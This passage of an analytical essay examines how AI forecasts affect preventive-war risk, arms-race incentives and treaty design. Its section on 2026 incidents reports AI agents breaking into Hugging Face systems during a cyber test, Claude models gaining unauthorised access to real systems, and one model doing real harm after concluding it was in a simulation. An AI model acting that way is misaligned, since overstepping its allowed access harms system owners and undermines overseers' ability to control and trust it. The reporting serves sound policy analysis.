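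Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a target that is not building anything. The 0.8 threshold helps explain this result. If B builds too often, A's suspicion reaches 0.8 and an attack becomes attractive. At that level of suspicion, one attack in five hits a state that has built nothing. If A lost nothing by attacking in the first period but still lost 0.1 by fighting in the second, the threshold would fall to 0.6. B would then have to build less often, and two attacks in five would be mistakes.

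They illustrate the theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States attacked without conclusive proof of a weapons programme, and the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq's government knew the state of its weapons programmes, so sharing its records honestly would have removed the danger if Washington had believed them.

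With AI, such an exchange would show that a rival was running a large project but perhaps not what the project would achieve. Both sides would then have to reason from its average effect. A project with a one in five chance of an effect of 0.5 has an average effect of 0.1. If it costs 0.1, B has no reason to build it to gain power, even if nobody is monitoring it. A forecast that the project is sure to succeed would give B a strong reason to build and A a strong reason to attack. The two sides would then need a 0.8 probability of detection.

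### Projects that pay for themselves

Nuclear weapons programmes cost money, whereas companies build AI systems hoping to make money. If a project covers its own costs, the right-hand side of Debs and Monteiro's condition is zero, and only certain detection satisfies it. The harm done by an attack could still deter B. With the extra loss of 0.2 from the two-period example and an effect of 0.5, deterring B would require a detection probability of about 0.71.

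Deterrence also fails if A would not carry out the attack. When the expected losses from war are large enough, as they may be between nuclear powers, B can build openly and A will accept the shift in power without fighting. Debs and Monteiro's reassuring result about visible investment therefore offers no general way to stop a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* studies detection for AI directly, with a two-stage model. Two states first decide how much oversight to impose on their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, each state can comply with an agreement to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. A state without enough oversight to see what its own industry is doing cannot prove to others that it is complying. Even if both states would prefer restraint, it can also fail because one doubts that the other will make its compliance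 verifiable.

In this model, what a forecast predicts matters as much as its accuracy. A credible forecast of danger would support an agreement, because a state that believes cheating could cause a catastrophe it would also suffer has some reason not to cheat. A forecast that AGI is near would undermine it, because little time would remain to punish cheating. Better detection would not solve that problem, since the other side might have no effective threat left by the time it discovered the cheating. Only penalties or rewards that take effect after AGI arrives might still work, and a dominant state could ignore many of those.

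Forecasts of new weapons also worsen the rivalry between the United States and China in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper's simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would gain from cooperation. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding either "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike strengthens the incentive to compete.

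### Evidence from the laboratory

These mechanisms are difficult to test on real wars because secrets and shifts in power usually occur together and governments rarely record their true estimates. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2017) separated the effects of commitment problems and private information in the laboratory. He varied whether bargaining players faced each one, then compared how often conflict followed.

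The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information did not significantly change how often players fought. If the same were true of governments, disclosing every secret would do little to prevent a war that one side wanted because it expected to grow weaker.

Quek's statistically insignificant result does not prove that secrets have no effect, and it applies only to the kind of private information he gave his players. In the two-period example, a secret about how far power will shift could matter a great deal. Quek's experiment supports the view that preventive incentives can survive full disclosure. But because it removed secrets rather than shared uncertainty, it does not measure how a public forecast would affect players who had all been equally ignorant.

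Tingley (2011) tested a related prediction in *The Dark Side of the Future*. Players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and he varied how likely the game was to continue. A greater chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes because players had more to lose from becoming weak, although repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish each other later. A forecast that AI will make the future far more valuable could similarly make a declining state more likely to attack, even if nobody's estimate of the balance of power changed.

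These experiments are evidence that people respond to the incentives in the models, a claim that some critics of rational bargaining theory would doubt. They cannot show where a government's threshold for preventive attack lies, because players in a laboratory risk only a few dollars and are accountable to nobody.

### Germany's forecast of Russian power

German leaders in 1914 acted on a forecast of decline. Russia's "Great Programme" was due to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the frontier faster. Gottlieb von Jagow, the secretary of state, later recalled a conversation in the spring of 1914 in which Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, told him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Moltke said he did not know how Germany could cope after that, and saw no alternative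 to a preventive war while it could still win.

Jagow made the same forecast in July, in the letter where he dismissed the coming "blustering" from St. Petersburg. He expected Russia to be ready for war within a few years and then to crush Germany with superior numbers, while Germany's alliance grew steadily weaker. He wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from a fight if one came.

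The forecast was fairly well known. In March 1914 a leading German newspaper, the *Kölnische Zeitung*, warned that Russia would be ready for war in 1917. Wohlforth (1987), in *The Perception of Power*, finds that governments across Europe believed Russian power was growing very quickly. Each side still had secrets about its plans and resolve, but Germany and Russia broadly agreed that power was shifting toward Russia, and that agreement did not produce a settlement.

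The threshold fits part of this history. In 1905 Russia had just lost to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so Germany's chances in a war were probably better than they ever were again, but Germany did not attack. One plausible reason is that few people then foresaw how fast Russia would recover. By 1914 the recovery was obvious, and talk of fighting sooner rather than later had become common among German generals. On this reading, better information about Russia's growth moved Germany above the threshold.

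Once Germany expected Russia to grow strong enough to make a preventive attack attractive, only a forecast of a weaker Russia could have reduced the danger. German estimates of Russian strength may have been too high. A general who wanted a larger army had reason to exaggerate the threat, and Germany destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg in the first month of the war. Yet the Russians had invaded East Prussia sooner than German planners expected. Nobody can check the forecast for 1917, because by then the war had helped cause a revolution in Russia.

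The case fits Debs and Monteiro's result less well, since Russia's investment was visible and Germany's power to attack did not deter Russia from making it. Some of the shift came from Russia's population and industry, which no Russian government would have given up. Germany had also just enlarged its own army, and had not offered Russia peace in return for cancelling the programme. Visible investment is easiest to deter when the builder can stop, knows it will be attacked if it continues, and trusts it will be left alone if it stops.

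The forecast may also have affected how Germany judged the crisis. Jagow reasoned that Russia wanted several more years of peace and would therefore probably give way over Serbia. Expecting a strong Russia in 1917 thus made a firm line in 1914 look both more necessary and less risky, but Russia did not give way. Historians still argue over how much the fear of Russia's growing strength mattered compared with Austria's aims, the hope that Britain would stay neutral and the pressure of mobilisation timetables. The case therefore illustrates the danger of a shared forecast of decline without showing how large that danger is.

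### What leaders believe about AI now

How better AI forecasts affect the risk of preventive war depends on what governments already believe. If most policymakers still treat superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, the probability they assign to it is well below any threshold for an attack. More accurate forecasts could then leave that risk unchanged or raise it.

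The later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, supports this concern. In a passage that Import AI quotes, it finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Import AI says this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely, but few advisers would want to leave policymakers uninformed.

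Withholding forecasts would not keep expectations of AI low for long, because companies and governments can watch it improve. It would also prevent leaders from preparing for real dangers, including the catastrophe that might persuade both sides to slow down. Some frightened governments may already have expectations high enough to motivate a preventive attack, in which case accurate forecasts could calm them.

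RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is. A government that judges unknown odds by the worst case would feel the pressure, while one that judges them by the average might wait. Greater clarity would reduce miscalculation, but it could also confirm a government's fears, so Kreps's hope that a faster, more transparent race would be more stable seems too simple.

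The rival can also read these forecasts. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, from an American think tank, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI develops. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, from a Chinese state-run newspaper, attacks the report for discussing military strikes on Chinese data centres as a way to stop China from reaching AGI first. It also says that the lead author, Jacob Stokes, conceded that such options risk escalation. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a credible threat of attack would persuade the rising state to hold back, but the newspaper responds with defiance and a call for international cooperation. An editorial is poor evidence of what Chinese planners think, but this one shows that Chinese state media can quickly present an American discussion of AGI's strategic effects as American plans for an attack.

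RAND has begun to study how such beliefs affect decisions, using a game called Breakwater. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a contest in which the United States or China might use cyberattacks, military force or other means against parts of the other's AI industry, to get ahead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The researchers want to know when competitors would attack, how beliefs about the course and timing of AI affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more stable. Their April paper offers initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, which are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide. A direct test of the threshold would give otherwise identical teams different forecasts and compare how often they attacked. Even then, players facing only an imagined nuclear war may take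 risks that real leaders would refuse.

In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller say that fears about AGI can be self-induced. Because the competition depends on expectations about the future, countries may misunderstand each other and behave unpredictably. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy puts resilience ahead of winning and relies less on accurate forecasts, because it favours measures that would help to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. In the two-period example, suppose sturdier defences kept A's chance of winning at 0.3 after the shift, instead of 0.1. Peace could then be worth 1.2 to A even if the shift were certain, compared with 1.1 from war, so no forecast of the shift would give A a reason to attack.

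## What can be learned only by building and deploying AI

Governments that want a better forecast of AI before they sign a treaty may find that the evidence does not exist yet. Some of it will appear only when a company trains its next model, or when millions of people start using it. If a treaty halts training, neither side will get the evidence that training would have produced.

### Four kinds of question

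Some questions need only analysis or small experiments. Designers of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, took nearly three years to settle where to put the layers that keep its internal signals at a steady scale. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recovered the accepted answer by training hundreds of small models. This took about as much computing power as a handful of training runs for models with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

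Other questions can be answered only with the full-scale system. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of testing the model itself.

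Wide deployment is the only good way to test many of AI's social and economic effects. The Economic Policy paper *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives examples such as the harm from misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Laboratory tests can show whether a model can do an accountant's tasks, but not whether firms will then dismiss their accountants.

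Finally, only a conflict would answer some military questions, such as whether an untested disarming strike would work. In Smith and Stam's model, battles make the two sides' forecasts converge, but by then the war has destroyed part of what a settlement would have saved.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Developers use scaling laws to move questions from the second group into the first. They usually forecast a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. OpenAI fitted the curve

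L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. C is the computing power used in training, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, and the prediction was very accurate.

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict how often GPT-4 would pass tests of writing short Python programs. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of these predictions were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

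Later research has made small experiments more useful. Lourie, Cho and colleagues find that scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, provided researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They could see no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, but obtained an accurate one when they tried 256. Early scaling laws were less reliable. Two influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, had conflicting results on how to divide extra computing power between more parameters and more data, and developers who followed the 2020 study trained their models on too little data.

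Even a good law becomes unreliable far from the data. Compare two possible curves:

L = 1 + 2C^(−0.1) and L = 1.5 + 1.5C^(−0.15).

Between C = 1 and C = 100, they never differ by more than 0.03, so a little measurement noise would hide the difference. At C = 1,000,000, one predicts a loss of 1.50 and the other 1.69. Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem in their transformer experiment. When they let each design have its own value of c, the design that the field had rejected appeared to perform better eventually, at sizes they had not tested, but this did not happen at any size when they assumed a common value.

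Forecasts are also harder for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error after its initial training. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), OpenAI increased the computing power for this stage more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. The paper describes how to extrapolate from smaller runs but warns that methods that look better at small scale can turn out worse at large scale.

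One proposed law for this stage gives a model's score as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ].

The score starts at R₀, is halfway up when C equals M, and levels off at A. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the score usually levels off beyond the reach of most training runs. A developer who has seen only the rising part of the curve therefore knows little about the ceiling. In the paper's tests, predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the computing power, but those for coding and planning varied more. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no such law exists for arbitrary training environments. One difficulty is that the model generates its own training data, which change as it improves.

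### From loss to abilities

Governments care about what a model can do, which its loss predicts only imperfectly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some abilities improve steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse.

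Some results are more hopeful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, for models with up to 17 billion parameters. Its simplest law assumes a fixed ratio of training data to parameters. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained a neural network to make the forecasts and reduced the average error across 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 percentage points. Neither method shows the economic or military value of a given score.

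The link between loss and ability also depends on the training data. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues, models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, but loss no longer predicts ability when the data differ. Two rival states could therefore exchange accurate loss figures and still not know whether their models had the same abilities.

### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

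Forecasts of loss also do not show how a model will behave once it has access to real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an error in an outside tester's set-up had left the models connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

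Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misbehaviour. It added new tests, but said that the most worrying behaviour was still difficult to find in advance.

Running a model also doesn't guarantee that its developer will notice a problem. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

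After an accident reveals a problem, smaller tests can sometimes measure it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave differently outside a simulation. According to the congressional letter, Mythos 5 did real harm in one of Anthropic's incidents after convincing itself that it was still in a simulation.

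### Who should run the experiment?

OpenAI's disclosure probably helped Anthropic find its own problem, and Anthropic gave up nothing for that help. Economists study such situations as strategic experimentation. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models several players who face the same uncertain option and can learn from one another's trials, so each is tempted to let the others do the experimenting.

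Suppose a trial costs 0.1 and its result is worth 0.15 to A and 0.15 to B, whoever runs it. A second trial would add nothing. If A runs the trial, A gains 0.05 and B gains 0.15, so each prefers that the other do it. If each decides at random without knowing the other's choice, then in equilibrium each runs the trial a third of the time. Four times out of nine, neither runs it, although both would gain if either did.

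Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, work out when players give up. One of their examples is health authorities testing a new drug against an established one. The established drug yields s. The new one yields g on average if it is good, and nothing if it is bad. N authorities that cooperate should continue testing until the probability that the new drug is good falls to

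μs ÷ [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs],

where μ is higher if the authorities are more impatient or if a good drug takes longer to show a success. If g is twice s and μ is 1, two cooperating authorities stop when the probability reaches 1/4. If each looks after only itself and both follow the same strategy, they stop at 1/3, just as a single authority would. They may therefore abandon a good drug too soon.

Bolton and Harris find an opposite effect, in which a player may experiment more now to encourage others to experiment sooner. This does not happen in Keller and colleagues' model, because everyone learns from the first success that the new option is good, and there is nothing more to learn.

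The authorities in this model start with the same prior and see every result, so their uncertainty is entirely shared. They still waste an opportunity because neither wants to take on the burden of finding the answer.

With AI, the builder may gain more than information. Suppose a side that builds alone also gains a lead worth 0.2 at the other's expense, while neither gains a lead if both build. Each side then does better by building, whatever the other does, as it would with any lead worth more than the 0.1 cost of the trial. In the last column of the table, each trial is also dangerous, causing an expected loss of 0.08 to both sides.

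| Who builds | Information only | Information and a lead | Information, a lead and danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Only A | A 0.05, B 0.15 | A 0.25, B −0.05 | A 0.17, B −0.13 |
| Both | A 0.05, B 0.05 | A 0.05, B 0.05 | A −0.11, B −0.11 |

In the last column, both sides still build, although each would be better off by 0.11 if neither did. If each trusted the other to keep the bargain, they could do slightly better still by letting A run a single trial and pay B between 0.13 and 0.17 not to build.

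Real developers also hide many of their results. This gives each developer less reason to wait for a rival's trial, since the rival may not publish what it finds, but it also leads developers to repeat experiments that others have already run.

### What a pause does to learning

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August.

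This pause was designed to allow some learning to continue, but smaller runs cannot reveal behaviour that appears only in larger models, however long the pause lasts. A treaty that banned larger runs until both sides had proof of their safety might never end, because the proof could require one of those runs, while a treaty with a fixed end date might expire before either side knew whether larger runs were safe.

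Pauses can interrupt safety research too. Many of OpenAI's experiments with Astra stopped until it could move them to more secure systems, though it moved safety work first. Anthropic suspended some of its model testing after its own cyber incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

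Whether delay helps people learn about harm depends on where the evidence comes from. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a planner who does not know whether AI is harmful. In a simplified version, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. The planner puts the chance of harm at 40%, so using AI in the first period loses 0.2 on average. But if that use reveals whether AI is harmful, the planner can stop if it is harmful and continue if it is safe, which adds 0.6 on average in the second period.

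| What reveals the harm | Can the planner withdraw AI? | Value of adopting now | Value of waiting one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only real use | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only real use | No | −0.4 | 0 |
| A laboratory test during the first period | Yes | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A laboratory test during the first period | No | −0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first two rows, the planner learns nothing by waiting, so waiting makes sense only when adoption is irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead assume that society learns about the risks over time, and they recommend gradual adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course in which a regulator chooses between immediate release and restricted testing and, after testing, uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

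Gans makes a good case for trying out AI whose harms people can notice and reverse. That case does not extend to a catastrophe, which nobody could undo. Anthropic also took months to notice its first incident, which casts doubt on the assumption that use reveals harm promptly.

Ignorance can also help keep the peace. If the next training run might make A fear decline enough to start a preventive war, a pause removes that reason to attack for as long as the pause lasts.

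### Would a faster race be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps bases her case against a long period of ambiguity on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself frighten another. States that cannot tell defence from preparation for attack assume the worst. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles because it lies in data, code and private computing clusters.

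Her case for speed depends on rivals being able to see the progress. They would need benchmark results and signs of how much computing power others were using, but not access to the models themselves. She acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stayed secret, so she suggests small, verifiable steps towards transparency. She also hopes that AGI would eventually help states simulate crises.

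Miles Brundage, in another chapter, argues that the problem is the speed of the competition. Companies have little time to make models safe, and the leading three say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. He notes that some companies once held models back for many months before releasing them, whereas outside testing now often takes days or weeks. Caution can also require more computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the amount used by the models it monitors.

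Brundage expects several kinds of crisis. In a "flash war", automated systems would respond to each other faster than people could intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock-market crash of May 2010. A state might also attack because it thought a rival was weeks away from neutralising its nuclear weapons. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and habits of restraint, but AI might change the military balance before governments could do the same. He also fears terrorist attacks using AI and a loss of control over AI systems.

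They would have to agree on how much shortening an ambiguous period would raise the annual risk of a major crisis, and on whether the danger would end with the period. If the period lasts 20 years and the annual risk is 3%, the total risk is about 46%. Shortening the period to five years reduces the total to 27% if the annual risk doubles to 6%, but raises it to 56% if the annual risk becomes 15%. In this example, the shorter period is safer only if the annual risk stays below about 11.5% and the danger ends when the period does. Brundage would probably reject the second condition, because he expects powerful AI to be dangerous in itself.

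Kreps and Brundage also expect different timetables. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is nearly right, there is little left of Kreps's ambiguous period to shorten, and governments have little time to build the transparency she wants.

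The 2026 incidents support Brundage's warning about accidents but do not show that competition caused them. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence that companies do not always put speed first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have been the first leading laboratory to slow work on one of its own models over cyber risks. But Axios also reports that in February Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause, citing the problem of one developer stopping while others continued.

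Kreps can cite the disclosures, which revealed previously hidden dangers to rivals and governments. But they followed accidents, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about how fast its research was accelerating. If competition makes developers both faster and more secretive, the race will cause the accidents Brundage fears without resolving the ambiguity that worries Kreps.

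## How uncertainty can make agreement easier

While neither of two governments knows which of them AI will favour, both may accept terms that the eventual leader would refuse once it knew it was ahead. If they wait for better evidence about AI, they may lose the chance of a deal.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Suppose two states are considering a rule that whichever of them comes to lead in AI must give the other 30% of the gains. Without the rule, they race, with a 15% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for either. With it, losing is less frightening, so both take more care and the risk falls to 5%. A state that puts its chance of leading at w expects 0.85w without the rule, and with it

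0.95 × [0.7w + 0.3(1 − w)].

A state gains from the rule if its chance of leading, w, is below about 0.61. Two states with even chances would both sign, since each expects about 0.48 with the rule and 0.43 without it. If both know that one of them has an 80% chance of leading, that state refuses, since it expects 0.59 with the rule and 0.68 without it.

Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, calls this kind of ignorance a "veil of uncertainty", citing the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan (1985). The veil comes from anything that makes it hard for people to predict how an institution will affect their interests over time. People behind it really cannot tell how they will fare, whereas people behind the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" only imagine that they do not know their own place in society.

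Brennan and Buchanan argued that people find it easier to agree on rules than on particular decisions, because a rule covers many cases and lasts a long time. A dairy farmer who would fight a cut in milk subsidies might support a general ban on political interference with prices, since he cannot easily predict how the ban would affect his income. This uncertainty gives him reason to choose rules he could accept in any position. Young drew on their book in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), which asks why states set up institutions for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar.

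An economist replies in *Magna Carta Club* that most constitutional rules lock in existing political advantages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this view, since it lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons and bars other members from acquiring them. Nearly every country joined, although all of them knew who had the bomb. Fearon's theory explains how this can happen, since a stronger side can get better terms. In the example, a state with an 80% chance of leading would accept a rule that took only 10% of the gains from the leader, if that rule reduced the risk of catastrophe as much. Uncertainty about who will lead therefore matters most when the terms have to be generous to the loser, perhaps because a small concession would not calm the race.

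For uncertainty to help, both governments also have to feel it. If each puts its own chance of leading at 70%, both refuse the 30% rule, although they cannot both be right. According to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, rivals may interpret the same uncertainty so differently that one side's sensible hedging looks like aggression to the other.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the argument to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). As projects near completion, they learn more about their relative prospects, and it becomes harder to persuade the front-runner that sharing is in its interest. He therefore favoured committing early to the principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. For instance, a company could adopt a "windfall clause", promising to share only profits above some enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. A company that thinks such profits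 unlikely gives up little by promising this. But Bostrom also saw that few governments will care enough to negotiate about superintelligence while it seems remote.

A promise that is easy to make under uncertainty can become expensive to keep. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its nonprofit parent. Uncertainty may have made this promise easier to give, but in 2025, when investors valued the company at hundreds of billions of dollars, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit took a stake of about a quarter.

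### Insurance and the Hirshleifer effect

Rivals who don't know which of them will win can also insure each other. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of ending up with all the gains from AI, and each values any share of the gains at the square root of that share. The gamble is worth 0.50 to each, while an equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Both therefore prefer to share, even if racing wastes no resources and endangers nobody.

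Suppose that before they sign, a perfectly reliable forecast shows that A will win. A then expects to get everything and will not share. Viewed from before the forecast, each side again has an even chance of getting everything, which is worth 0.50 to it. Each would have given up as much as a quarter of the gains to sign before the forecast.

Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, models people who own claims to future supplies of corn, some of which pay out only in one possible future. People can trade these claims to protect themselves against the future that would hurt them. If somebody announces which future will occur before trading opens, the owners of worthless claims have nothing to trade. Hirshleifer concludes that risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

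A less reliable forecast does less damage. The table assumes that A and B first see the forecast and then divide the gains in proportion to the new odds.

| How often the forecast is right | Least the likely winner accepts | Most the other side concedes | Value of the deal to each side, judged before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
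| 90% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A deal remains possible until the forecast is perfect, but it protects the likely loser less and less.

Hirshleifer qualifies his conclusion by noting that the news no longer hurts people if they trade before it comes out. Trading early works for claims that a court will enforce, but a state that learned it was going to win could repudiate a treaty it had already signed. To be protected, its rival would need to receive something at the signing that the winner could not take back.

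News can also improve decisions. A forecast that a particular way of training AI is dangerous might save both sides from disaster, and that gain could easily outweigh the lost insurance. The Hirshleifer effect is a good reason to avoid early news about who will win, but not news about what could go wrong.

Each government still has a reason to find out early and alone. In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, public news about the future leaves everyone's expected utility unchanged at 9.54. A single person who learns the news privately expects 10.21, or 10.88 if free to speculate, at other people's expense. Secret forecasts can also destroy the insurance. If A alone knew who would win, it would agree to an equal split only when it was going to lose. B would then infer from A's willingness to sign that B was going to win, and would refuse.

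### Making the terms depend on what happens

Governments that disagree about the future can use their disagreement to reach a deal. Suppose A puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 80% and B puts it at 20%. They agree that A will get 70% of the gains if takeoff is fast, and B will get 70% if it is slow. Each side expects

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

The shares always add up to 1, but the shares the two sides expect add up to 1.24, because each thinks the other has taken the losing side of a bet. This is a contingent agreement, a deal whose terms depend on an event that both sides can observe later.

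A contingent deal can succeed where every fixed division fails. Suppose both sides agree that A would have a 0.8 chance of winning a conflict over AI after a fast takeoff and a 0.2 chance after a slow one, and that a conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Given their different forecasts, each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.68, so each wants at least 0.58. No fixed split satisfies both, but the contingent deal does. It also gives A no reason to fight if takeoff turns out to be fast, because A would then expect 0.7 from a conflict, the same as it gets from the deal.

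The two sides have to bet on the question they disagree about. If they agree about the speed of takeoff but disagree about whether a fast takeoff would make A's lead decisive, terms that depend only on speed will not help.

Hirshleifer also shows how people who disagree can spend too much on finding out who is right. In his example, a horse race costs $100 to stage, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. But several owners are each convinced that their own horse will win and expect to make $90 from the race, so they pay for it together. Two governments that both expected AI to prove them right might likewise support a large training run that neither would want if they agreed about the odds.

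### Choosing the trigger

Both sides must be able to observe the event that decides the terms. METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how easily a trigger based on a test score could lead to a dispute. The negotiators would have to settle in advance which test to use, who would run it and how to count doubtful results.

The trigger must also be hard to manipulate. In the example, it moves 40% of the gains from one side to the other, so A would have a strong reason to tune its models to the test and B to hide its best results. A might even bring about a fast takeoff by racing, and the agreement would then reward what a slowdown is meant to prevent. A sliding scale would reduce the temptation to cheat near a threshold. If A's share rose by one percentage point with each small step on an index, a slightly inflated score would gain A very little.

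Finally, both sides must still accept the terms after the trigger reveals a shift in power. If a fast takeoff raised A's chance of winning a conflict to 0.95, A could expect 0.85 by force and would no longer accept 0.7. The two sides could instead agree on a split of 85% and 15%, which both would value at 0.71 beforehand. But the closer a fast takeoff comes to making A dominant, the less the deal can offer B when B most needs protection.

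### How existing commitments compare

The same idea can support a slowdown. In an if-then commitment, a government or company promises to take some precaution if a specified danger appears. A sceptic gives up little by making this promise. If B would lose 0.2 by stopping but thinks there is only a 5% chance that the danger will ever appear, B expects to lose just 0.01 on average from the promise. A more worried rival may value the same promise highly.

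The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 had a clause of this kind. It limited the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States armed its next battleships with 16-inch guns. Everyone could see whether the condition had been met, and nobody had to enforce the consequence, because the clause only released countries from a restriction. Britain had been unable to wait before ordering its guns, so it kept the smaller ones.

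AI companies have made more demanding commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

Their triggers are often hard to observe. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research produced different results on consecutive days, depending on which models the company counted. OpenAI partly avoided this difficulty with Astra by tightening its controls without waiting for proof of critical cyber capabilities. A trigger that requires only serious doubt is easier to apply, but it will also cause more unnecessary pauses.

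Manipulation is a more serious weakness, because a company usually tests its own models and has a commercial reason to want a result that permits release. Outside evaluators such as METR help, but they need the company's invitation.

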